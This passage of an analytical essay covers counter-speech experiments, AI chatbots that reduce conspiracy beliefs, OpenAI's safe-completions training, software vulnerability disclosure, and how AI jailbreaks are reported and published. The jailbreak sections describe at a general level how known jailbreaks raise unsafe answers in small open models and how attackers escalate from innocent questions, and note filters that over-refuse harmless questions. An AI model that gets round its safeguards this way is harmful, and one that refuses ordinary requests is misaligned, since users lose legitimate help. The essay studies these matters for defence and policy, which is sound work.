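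Hangartner and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic messages to receive an appeal to empathy, a joke, a warning about consequences or no reply. Only the appeals to empathy had consistent effects. According to Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*, people who got one posted about a third fewer racist or xenophobic messages than the control group.

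Some of the same researchers later looked at onlookers as well. *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with the senders of 2,102 xenophobic tweets. Without a reply, 5.1 percent of senders deleted the tweet. When a reply encouraged them to see things from the target's side, for instance by recalling a time when somebody had attacked them online, 8.7 percent did, or about one extra deletion for every 28 replies. Simple disapproval had no clear effect, and no message clearly changed what senders posted over the next four weeks.

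Tweets that received one of the perspective-taking replies averaged 0.9 likes, compared with 2.0 for tweets that got no reply. Gennaro and colleagues counted deleted tweets as having no likes, but there were far too few extra deletions to explain a fall of more than half, unless senders mostly deleted the popular tweets. The replies may therefore have discouraged other people from showing support, but the evidence is weak because the result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing several outcomes. Retweets also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance.

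Few senders changed their minds in public. Of their 418 replies to the researchers' accounts, 13 were apologies and 180 repeated the hostile message or attacked the account.

*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analysed more than 130,000 naturally occurring discussions on German Twitter over four years from 2015. Hate was lowest after people stated a plain opinion without insults, even if they offered no facts. The study matched similar tweets to make the comparison fairer, but people may still be more willing to speak calmly in discussions that are already going well.

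### When a language model writes the reply

Writing thousands of replies by hand is slow and unpleasant, so several teams have tried using AI to write them. *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) tested this in the summer of 2024 on 2,664 Twitter users who had posted hate. Some got a reply that the language model Llama 3 had written for their particular post, others got a stock message, and a control group got nothing. Both kinds of reply came in an empathetic version and a version that warned about consequences. The researchers then tracked the users for two weeks.

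The stock warnings reduced hate speech, but the tailored AI replies did not and may have increased it. VOX-Pol's *Automatically Generating Counter-Speech* reports that users posted more hate after receiving the replies. The researchers suspect that users recognised the replies as AI-written and resented it. The warnings' success is also puzzling, because warnings had no consistent effect in Hangartner's experiment. It is too early to say which type of message works best.

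Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues had earlier tested how AI-written replies affect a tweet's audience rather than its author. In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (2023), they posted 753 replies under tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees in Poland. Engagement fell by more than 20 percent among tweets with at least ten views. This is consistent with Bär and colleagues' findings, since a reply can annoy a tweet's author and still discourage readers from sharing the tweet.

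More recent work suggests that tailoring counter-speech better could help. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) gave models information about the user, the conversation and the community's norms. But it measured how good the replies seemed, and a reply can seem good without changing what the person it answers does next.

### Long conversations with conspiracy believers

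AI has been more successful at changing minds when people agreed to talk to it. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it with evidence that addressed their reasons. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief by about 20 percent, and the effect was still there two months later. On the study's 0 to 100 scale, that would take someone from 80 to 64, so many participants presumably remained believers.

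*Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern about it, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The researchers had inconsistently applied their rules for excluding participants, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data with 2,094 participants instead of 2,190, and their estimate is still about 20 percent.

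Follow-up studies found similar results. *Just the facts* tested eight variations of the conversations on 1,297 people, and most made little difference to the effect. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes a test on 1,514 Americans with conspiracy theories about two recent events, the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The chatbot could also reduce these beliefs, though it had much less evidence to draw on. Other studies found reductions in election denial (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, in *Dialogues on Democracy*) and in antisemitic conspiracy theories (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*). However, at least one of the original three researchers worked on each of the last three projects, so they are not independent replications.

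The contrast with Bär's experiment probably has more to do with the setting than with AI. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which the conversations worked whether or not participants thought they were talking to a human. Bär's users were strangers who received a public rebuke they hadn't asked for, while Costello's had volunteered for a private conversation in which they could answer back.

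These studies mainly measured what people believed. People who are less sure of a theory may well share it less, but the results don't show how much less.

### When silence is better

Answering a claim can also spread it. Strategic silence means choosing not to report or rebut a claim, to avoid introducing it to people who haven't heard it. Mother Jones faced this choice with *A Clarinetist, a High School Student, and Some Climate Deniers* (2026), its article about a paper, produced with AI's help, which claimed that the oceans are not warming. Kevin Trenberth, a climate scientist, called the paper nonsense and did not want to waste time on it. But the paper was hardly obscure, since one of the lead author's posts already had nearly half a million impressions.

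Whether a rebuttal reduces belief in a false claim can depend on how many people have already seen the claim. Suppose 500,000 people have seen it and 50,000 of them believe it. A newspaper's rebuttal reaches a fifth of the believers and persuades a fifth of those, so 2,000 people stop believing. The article also introduces the claim to a million new readers. If more than one in 500 of them believes it despite the rebuttal, the article creates more believers than it removes. If 10 million people had already seen the claim, with the same share of believers, the rebuttal would persuade 40,000 people, and one in 25 new readers would have to believe the claim to cancel the benefit.

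Silence is therefore most attractive when a claim is obscure and the person answering it has a large audience. Once most of the audience has heard the claim, silence protects few people and leaves believers without a reply.

The field experiments on replies offer only slight evidence on this. Gennaro and colleagues didn't use neutral replies as a comparison because they worried these might make hateful tweets more visible. Their comparison group got no reply, so any extra visibility from the perspective-taking replies is already included in the result, and the tweets still got fewer likes. This is mildly reassuring about replying to an ordinary user, but it doesn't show what happens when a newspaper covers a tweet that had two likes.

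Fact-checking organisations could test this more directly, because they usually find more obscure claims than they can cover. They could choose at random which ones to rebut, then compare how often people later searched for and shared the rebutted and unrebutted claims.

Reporting on a harmful tool carries a greater risk than reporting on a false claim, because readers can reject a claim printed next to its rebuttal, but they can use a nudify app once they know its name. People were still searching for DeepNude years after it closed. A journalist can often describe the harm without naming the tool, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did with Websites A and B.

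A chatbot avoids much of this problem because it talks to one person at a time. If it corrects only the claims that a user brings up, it doesn't expose anyone new to those claims.

### Giving the safe part of an answer

Someone who asks for dangerous instructions hasn't made a claim that a chatbot could correct. Until recently, developers mostly trained models either to answer such a request in full or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a third option, which OpenAI adopted for GPT-5.

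"From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions: Toward Output-Centric Safety Training" argues that refusal training makes models rely too much on how a request sounds. OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, gave full technical details when a request was worded neutrally but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded more suspicious. "Safe-completions" training, which has two stages, judges the answer instead.

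In the first stage, OpenAI attaches its written policy on a sensitive subject to a prompt about that subject and has a model reason about the policy before answering. A second model discards answers that break the policy. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining answers with the policy text removed from the prompts, so the model has to learn the policy. It learns to answer harmless questions fully, give general guidance without usable detail when a subject is restricted, and decline with a reason and an alternative when no part of the request is safe.

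In the second stage, the model practises on more prompts and receives a reward for each answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well or suggesting something safer. This table uses invented scores to show how the formula works.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
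|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with a useful alternative | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General explanation without usable detail | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| The same explanation with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The formula gives lower rewards to both dangerous answers and useless ones. But as the last row shows, it can also reward a small violation if the extra detail is helpful enough, even though Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as strict adherence to the policy.

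OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity to fit the new training. Refusals now depend on whether the answer would make wrongdoing materially easier, rather than on whether the user is seeking advice on wrongdoing. A question about how car thieves work can now get a broad overview of well-known methods. A user who announces a plan to blow up a building should still get a refusal, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

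### How well safe-completions work

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The first pair were experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The second pair were o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, a more realistic comparison but a less informative one about the training, because those models differ in many other ways. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged pairs of answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts related to illegal activity.

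| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than its pair |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Experimental model, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The gain in helpfulness is large, and comparing the two experimental models suggests that it comes from the new training. Those models differ little in safety, but reviewers rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe with the new training, so the remaining mistakes seem to be milder.

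A larger test, in which an AI model graded the answers to about 9,000 prompts, gave broadly similar results. The experimental model became safer on requests that could have a good or bad purpose. It did slightly worse than the refusal-trained model on openly malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less serious. One might expect small violations from the reward formula, but they don't show that the formula was the cause.

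On malicious requests, the average helpfulness of safe answers rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. The gain is modest, because a bare refusal scores 1 and an answer with some safety education scores 2. A model could gain a whole point by adding a warning. Still, Zheng and colleagues found that people dislike bare refusals, so even a warning may keep some users from leaving for another chatbot.

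The results for biology may matter more because the possible harm is much greater. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an AI grader rated 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. These percentages cover only the unsafe answers, so they show how harmful the failures were, not how often they occurred.

OpenAI ran all these tests on its own models and graded single answers. It didn't measure whether users tried again or what they could assemble from several partial answers. A general explanation might satisfy a curious person who would otherwise have looked for a jailbreak, but it might also teach a determined one the right terms for the next question. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers often start with a legitimate-sounding discussion and move towards the details.

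*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more cautious approach, which leaves unchanged which requests a model refuses but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives to the refusals. This should give an attacker less to build on, but would also be less useful to a student with an innocent question.

### What an answer cannot undo

Counter-speech works by changing what people believe or how they want to behave. It suits conspiracy theories, which lose much of their power when people stop believing them. But condemning working instructions for a weapon doesn't make them any less usable, and if the instructions contain a mistake, a detailed correction would make them more dangerous.

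If pupils think a fake sexual image of their teacher is real, a reply telling them it's fake may protect her reputation. But they have still seen it, and the discussion may lead others to look for it. Asking the poster to delete it might occasionally work, but in Gennaro's experiment, more than nine in ten tweets stayed up even after the most effective replies. A victim who wants the image gone needs the platform to remove it.

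Safe partial answers have a similar limit. They work when the danger is in the details, as with many questions about biology or computer security, because the general explanation is useful without those details. But a request for a nude picture of a real classmate has no harmless part for the chatbot to provide.

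## Disclosure and secrecy in software security

Software companies can patch flaws, much as AI developers can patch jailbreaks, so publicity about a flaw can protect people as well as endanger them. Security researchers have argued for decades about how much to publish and when.

### Why security researchers distrust secrecy

Auguste Kerckhoffs made the argument about military codes in 1883. He wrote that a cipher system should not depend on secrecy, and that it should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. The only secret in such a system is the key, a setting that its users can change. An army that loses a cipher machine can change its keys overnight, but replacing the design of every machine could take years. The mathematician Claude Shannon later reduced the principle to the assumption that the enemy knows the system.

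Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, describe how this view became the consensus in computer security. They accept that hiding how a program works can make it harder to attack, since an attacker first has to work out what it does. But they object to relying on secrecy as the main defence, which security researchers dismissively call security by obscurity. Any flaw in the program is still there for others to find, and the program's owner may feel safer than they are. When researchers publish flaws, other programmers also learn which mistakes to avoid.

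Publication may also push companies to act. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote in 2004 that software companies used to deny their flaws and not bother to fix them, until people began to publish flaws routinely. His account comes from experience rather than measurement, and Park and Park acknowledge that the consensus against secrecy also rests more on experience than on formal evidence.

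### Full and coordinated disclosure

In the late 1980s and 1990s, people who found flaws often shared them through online magazines and email lists such as Bugtraq. Full disclosure means publishing everything about a flaw at once, so users and attackers learn of it on the same day, possibly before a patch exists. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer privately and waits to publish so there is time for a patch. Hall and colleagues describe coordinated disclosure as today's accepted practice, though people still argue about how long the delay should be. CyberScoop gives 90 days as the conventional deadline.

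The delay puts users at risk if attackers already know about the flaw, because users who haven't heard of it can't protect themselves. Without a deadline, a company could leave the flaw unrepaired indefinitely. Many companies now also run bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting flaws to them.

### When secrecy helps the defender

Soldiers and spies, by contrast, have a tradition of secrecy. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), a post to a mailing list, the law professor Peter Swire set the slogan "no security through obscurity" against the wartime warning that loose lips sink ships. In his article *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), he examines when each is right.

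Swire's model ranks the relevant factors as high or low, not numerically. According to Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), one factor is how much an attacker learns from each attack. An army that storms a fort may lose so many soldiers to a hidden trap that it can't try again, so the trap is worth hiding. Someone with a copy of a program can test thousands of inputs at home. They lose almost nothing with each failure and may learn a little more, so whatever the developer hid probably won't stay hidden for long. Secrecy does help an eavesdropper, because people who know someone is listening can stop talking.

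Swire concluded that there is no necessary difference between computer security and physical security. Aitel (2004), who worked at the security company Immunity, rejected this, pointing out that people know if somebody has stolen their chair but may not know if somebody has hacked them. This matters for the model because attackers who go unnoticed can keep learning while the defender learns nothing.

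A company may also keep secrets for reasons that have little to do with safety. Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats competition as a separate motive, as when a firm protects a trade secret. A firm that keeps its code secret for commercial reasons can easily claim to be protecting its customers.

### A model of who looks for flaws

In October 2026 Park and Park published what they describe as the first game-theoretic analysis of security by obscurity. The players are good hackers, who report flaws so that the developer can fix them, and bad hackers, who exploit or sell them. Systems are either open, meaning easy to examine, or closed, meaning that a hacker has to spend time or money, or take a legal risk, to examine them.

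Each hacker chooses one system to search, or none, without seeing what the others choose. The first to find a flaw in a system wins it. A hacker's chance of winning is their share of the total skill aimed at that system:

chance of winning = own skill weight / total skill weight of everyone searching the system

The payoff is the reward for winning multiplied by the chance of winning, minus the cost of searching. Bad hackers tend to get larger rewards because a ransom or black-market sale usually pays more than a bug bounty.

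In an example of the model with invented numbers, two equally skilled hackers each have a one in five chance of being bad. A flaw is worth 12 to a bad hacker and 4 to a good one, and examining the closed system costs 3. Suppose each hacker expects the other to choose the closed system if bad and the open one if good. If both choose the same system, each wins half the time.

| Hacker | Chance of winning the closed system | Payoff from the closed system | Chance of winning the open system | Payoff from the open system |
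|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90% | 0.9 × 12 − 3 = 7.8 | 60% | 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 |
| Good | 90% | 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6 | 60% | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 |

The bad hacker does better with the closed system and the good hacker does better with the open one. Each correctly predicted the other's choice and neither gains by switching, which game theorists call an equilibrium. The effort of examining the closed system has deterred only the people who would have reported its flaws.

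In this example, both hackers are good 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and the closed system is then safe simply because nobody examines it. Park and Park's main result holds only when there are enough hackers to make that unlikely. If an average of five hackers independently choose to search a system, the chance that none does is below 1 percent. With enough hackers, a bad one is more likely to win any closed system than any open one, and the reverse is true of good hackers.

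The number of hackers needed depends mostly on how much the rewards of good and bad hackers differ. Park and Park assumed that a fifth of hackers are bad and calculated cautious upper limits on the number needed for a range of costs and skill differences. When bad hackers' rewards averaged twice those of good hackers, 6 to 28 hackers were enough. When the average rewards were 2 and 1.9, the limit ranged from 15 to 4,303. The result is therefore fairly reliable for popular software with valuable flaws, and weaker for an obscure program that few people would attack.

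The proof also assumes that some good hackers can examine open systems without effort, for instance because they come across flaws by accident. If examining a system takes everyone even a little effort, a very crowded open system eventually attracts only the most motivated hackers, who tend to be bad. Park and Park argue that open systems would still be safer with realistic numbers of hackers, but don't prove it. They also assume that good and bad hackers have the same range of skill, and acknowledge that other differences between the groups could strengthen or weaken the result.

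More importantly, the model stops when somebody finds a flaw, so it counts a find by a good hacker as a success even though the developer may take months to fix it. Park and Park report that AI tools now find flaws faster than people can check and fix them, leaving a growing backlog. They expect this to strengthen their case, since good hackers gain less from reporting flaws that nobody fixes. But AI might also make closed systems much easier to examine, which would reduce the difference between open and closed systems that the result depends on.

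The model supports Kerckhoffs's advice not to rely on a hidden design. It doesn't settle what to do with a flaw someone has already found, because publishing the flaw shows attackers exactly where to look.

### Rescorla's case for leaving flaws alone

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* considers a researcher who is the first to discover a flaw. If the researcher discloses it, the developer releases a patch, and attackers start breaking into computers whose owners haven't installed the patch. If the researcher keeps quiet, there may be no attacks. But a malicious person could find the same flaw and use it secretly, and the public attacks would still follow once the secret came out.

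Let p be the chance that a malicious person finds the flaw. Disclosure reduces the expected harm only if

p × (secret harm + public harm) > public harm

This depends heavily on p, which Rescorla thought was very small. He reasoned that if a program had only a few flaws, researchers would find fewer each year as they ran out. He looked at four operating systems from 1996 to 2000, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no reliable decline in the rate of discovery as they aged. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. A steady rate suggests a huge supply of flaws, so two people would rarely find the same one, and fixing one would hardly reduce the number left for attackers.

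But a steady rate could also come from more people searching for a shrinking number of flaws. Rescorla acknowledged that he had no way to measure how hard people were looking. He also assumed that people find flaws more or less at random, but Thor Lancelot Simon, who debated the paper with him on a mailing list, had found from experience that researchers tend to find the same ones. In his reply, Rescorla (2004) agreed that nobody had studied this enough. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, found signs that flaws in the operating system OpenBSD were running out, although a later analysis with more data showed this happening later and more slowly than he had predicted.

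Rescorla argued that waiting to disclose a flaw could be better even if somebody was certain to find it eventually, because people generally prefer a harm in several years to the same harm now. Using discount rates of 3 to 12 percent a year, he calculated that immediate disclosure would be worthwhile only if attacks made while the flaw was secret made malicious discovery 12 to 52 percent more harmful overall than disclosure. He doubted that they would, partly because some observers thought that malicious hackers' secrets usually came out within about a month. Later evidence that a careful group can keep a flaw secret for years makes that estimate doubtful.

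Rescorla limited his argument to routine flaws of familiar kinds. He thought research into new kinds of flaw, or into automatic ways of finding and defending against them, might well be worthwhile. His argument is therefore compatible with one of Hall and colleagues' main reasons for publishing, that programmers learn from new mistakes. Rescorla was more sceptical that companies could be shamed into writing safer software, and found no good evidence that they could.

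### How often two people find the same flaw

Governments need to know how often different people find the same flaw, because intelligence agencies and police forces use secret flaws to break into computers. In the United States, officials from several agencies meet to decide which flaws to keep secret and which to report to developers. If a foreign government or a criminal is likely to find the same flaw, keeping it secret leaves American computers exposed.

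Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long-standing ties to the US military, obtained data on secret software flaws that a private group collected between 2002 and 2016. In *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), Ablon reports that such flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years. According to The Intercept (2017), a patch or upgrade made about a quarter of them useless in less than 18 months, while another quarter lasted ten years or more.

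For *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected records of more than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and counted how many had been reported by two separate parties.

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft bulletins from 2002 to 2004 that credited more than one finder | Just under 8% |
| RAND | Secret flaws that became public | 0.87% in 90 days, 5.7% in a year, 40% in 14 years |
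| Herr and colleagues | Flaws that two parties reported, all software | 12.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | The same, Chrome only | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | The same, Android only | 21.9% |

By RAND's figures, 5.7 percent of the flaws became public within one year and 40 percent within 14 years. At a constant 5.7 percent a year, about 56 percent would have become public by then. The rate therefore fell over time, probably because the flaws that were easiest to find came out first.

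RAND's figures may also understate how often other people find the same flaws. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the study measured how often flaws became public, while critics of government secrecy mostly worry about other people finding them. If a second group found a flaw and kept it secret, that discovery would not appear in the data. The sample is also small, and flaws from a single group may not be typical.

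The figures from Herr and colleagues could be too low or too high. Developers usually fix a flaw after the first report, which leaves little time for a second, so many more people might have found the same flaws if they had stayed unrepaired. But large numbers of people search popular browsers and phones for flaws, often for money. Herr and colleagues also counted Google as one of the two parties when its own staff or testing software found a flaw that somebody else reported. A rare flaw that an intelligence agency spent months looking for might have a much lower chance of rediscovery.

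An earlier version of the study gave higher figures, estimating that 15 to 20 percent of flaws had a second finder within a year, as The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported. In *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), Herr and Schneier explained that many of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. They also withdrew a claim that their rates applied to the secret flaws held by the National Security Agency.

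For Chrome and Android, over 60 percent of second reports of the same flaw came within a month of the first. This suggests that people often search the same part of a program at the same time, perhaps after a new tool or a related flaw draws attention to it. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years, and then a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it independently within a few days. When someone finds a flaw in popular software, others may therefore soon find it too.

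### How the rate changes the decision

At a constant 5.7 percent a year, the chance that somebody else finds a secret flaw within three years is

1 − 0.943³ ≈ 16 percent

At 20 percent a year, close to the top of the range that Herr and colleagues first reported, it is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49 percent

Suppose the software will go out of use in three years, and anyone else who finds the flaw is malicious. If the flaw becomes public, attackers will break into 100 computers before their owners install the patch. If a malicious person finds it before it becomes public, they will secretly break into another 200. From these invented numbers, Rescorla's formula gives the expected number of break-ins for each choice. The second row of the table assumes that owners install patches much faster, so publicity leads to only 20 break-ins.

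| Speed of patching | Keep secret, 5.7% a year | Keep secret, 20% a year | Disclose now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 48 | 146 | 100 |
| Fast | 36 | 107 | 20 |

Secrecy is better only when patching is slow and the rediscovery rate is the lower of the two, and disclosure is better in the other three cases. The speed of patching can therefore matter as much as the chance of rediscovery. Patching has probably become faster since Rescorla wrote, because browsers and phones now install many updates automatically. He expected automatic patching to make disclosure look more attractive.

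The choice also depends on who the second finder probably is. If it is a researcher who reports the flaw, keeping the flaw secret causes no secret break-ins and only delays the public ones. If half of second finders are like this, then with a rediscovery rate of 20 percent a year and slow patching, the expected number of break-ins from secrecy falls from 146 to 98, slightly fewer than from disclosure. Theft makes secrecy riskier, since a secret can get out even if nobody rediscovers the flaw. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked some of the National Security Agency's hacking tools, and Herr and colleagues note that only one of the five serious flaws in the leak was already known from earlier attacks.

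The calculation leaves out what the holder gains by keeping the flaw secret. An intelligence agency might accept some extra break-ins to get information about a terrorist group, but a security researcher with no use for the flaw gains nothing from secrecy.

### More attacks now, fewer exposed computers later

Disclosure can increase attacks for a while even when it reduces them in the long run. Rescorla cites a study by Browne and colleagues, one of the few at the time with data on real attacks. It found that the total number of attacks using a flaw grew roughly with the square root of the time since its disclosure. If attacks follow that pattern, half of those in the first 100 days come in the first 25, when the fewest people have had time to install a patch.

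The type of information published also mattered. Browne and colleagues found relatively few attacks when only a description of the flaw was available, and many more once somebody had released a tool for exploiting it. A researcher who publishes a description and a patch, but no working tool, may therefore give defenders most of the benefit while helping fewer attackers. But a patch alone can still help attackers. Rescorla reported persistent rumours that hackers studied patches to find the flaws they fixed, so a company that repairs a flaw quietly may not keep it secret for long.

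In a hypothetical example of the timing, a few criminals are already using a flaw in 1,000,000 computers to break into 1,000 of them a month. A researcher discovers the flaw and publishes it with a patch. Each month after that, attackers break into 1 percent of the computers that are still vulnerable, and owners patch half of the vulnerable computers by the end of the month.

| Month after disclosure | Vulnerable computers | Break-ins with disclosure | Break-ins with continued secrecy |
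|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 250,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 125,000 | 1,250 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 62,500 | 625 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 488 | 5 | 1,000 |

After three months, disclosure has led to 17,500 break-ins, compared with 3,000 under secrecy. From the fifth month, though, disclosure leads to fewer break-ins each month than secrecy would, and its total levels off at about 20,000. Secrecy would reach that total after 20 months, with all 1,000,000 computers still vulnerable. A study that covered only the first three months would therefore make disclosure look almost six times worse than secrecy.

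The long-run benefit of disclosure disappears if too many computers never get the patch. If one in ten stays vulnerable permanently and attackers don't lose interest, they will keep breaking into more than 1,000 computers a month, and disclosure will never become better than secrecy. Old routers, medical equipment and abandoned programs may stay vulnerable this way because nobody updates them. The case for disclosure is strongest when a patch exists and nearly everyone installs it, which may not always be true for AI models.

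## How jailbreaks are reported and published

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write convincing text, but held back the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. The company called its gradual release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", another name for coordinated disclosure. Researchers who published similar models also took their arguments from software security. They argued that attackers could easily build such a model themselves, that people need to study a threat to defend against it, and that secrecy doesn't work. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2 to prove how easily others could build one.

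Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubt that the lessons of software security carry over easily to AI research. They compare what attackers gain from a publication with what defenders gain. Attackers gain little if they would have got the knowledge anyway or can't use it. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. Defenders gain if the finding is new to them, a good fix exists and the fix can reach everyone who needs it.

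Software flaws usually meet those conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Door locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing the locks building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible.

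Some uses of AI exploit social habits, which can be even harder to change than locks are to replace. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and a software patch won't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

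They were writing about research that gives people new abilities, such as generating text, rather than jailbreaks. A jailbreak is closer to a software flaw, because a company can change a model it hosts and every user gets the change at once. But jailbreaks differ from software flaws in several ways that weaken the case for publishing them.

### Why a jailbreak is harder to fix

A warning about a software flaw lets computer owners protect themselves by installing the patch or switching the program off. A public warning about a jailbreak does less good, except to businesses that have built the model into their own products. The person using the jailbreak is usually a customer of the company whose safeguards they are evading, and the people who may be harmed, such as the targets of a scam, have no patch they can install.

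The same jailbreak may also work on many companies' models. Each developer has to retrain its own models or filters, and some will finish long before others. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL software library, also affected many companies, but one corrected version of the library served everyone who used it.

A patch may block only some uses of a jailbreak. Suppose 100 people are using one. Publication raises the number to 2,000 and leads the company to make a patch that blocks 90 percent of them. Then 200 people still succeed, twice as many as before. The patch would have to block more than 95 percent for publication to reduce successful use. If the finder had reported the jailbreak privately and the company had made the same patch, only 10 people would still succeed. Publication therefore needs some other benefit to justify it, such as forcing a company to act on a report it would have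 ignored.

A broader filter stops more jailbreaks but tends to block more harmless questions. According to the technology site BGR, the first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters against jailbreaks, worked but refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power. The filter Anthropic added after the Fable 5 jailbreak had a similar drawback. A software patch can cause problems too, but it can usually make a program safe without making it less useful.

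Nobody can patch every copy of an open-weight model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight such models by MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 percent with plain harmful requests to 18.65 percent when the testers added widely known jailbreaks. It rose by about 21 percentage points on average for the three smaller models, which implies that it hardly changed overall for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers when jailbreaks were added, possibly because they recognised the style of a known jailbreak and refused whatever came with it.

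Old, public jailbreaks can still work against small open models, which are the models most people can run at home. The sample is too small to show how general this is.

### Where a report goes

Many companies give people nowhere to report a jailbreak. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these, 36 percent had no public channel for reporting any kind of flaw, and only 18 percent mentioned AI flaws. Eleven mentioned jailbreaks, and eight of those did not accept them as eligible reports.

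Google's reasons were that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Other companies, discussing AI flaws in general, objected that reports often showed no measurable harm or that their staff couldn't reproduce the result. These are reasonable grounds for not paying for every report. But people who expect a company to reject their report have little reason to submit it privately, and they can get some recognition by posting the jailbreak online.

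Even people willing to report a jailbreak may not know where to send it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems let the reporter stay anonymous. It found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Someone with a jailbreak that works on five companies' models might therefore have to fill in five different forms.

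Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to replace those forms with a single one. The reporter first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, FLARE-AI directs the reporter to the proper authorities and stops the report, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

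For everything else, the answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30. FLARE-AI then suggests who should receive the report, based on the models listed in it, and produces a version that the recipients' computers can sort automatically. The reporter can download this version without sending it to anyone, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy. It accepts reports of any kind of flaw, including jailbreaks that a company's own policy might exclude. This approach draws on work that Longpre and others published in 2025.

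Sending a jailbreak report to more people raises the risk that one of them leaks it before a patch exists. If each recipient had a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak among ten recipients would be almost 10 percent. That risk may be worth accepting if all ten have models to fix, but not if several of them only collect statistics.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, and some security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had found. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

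### One notice for eight companies

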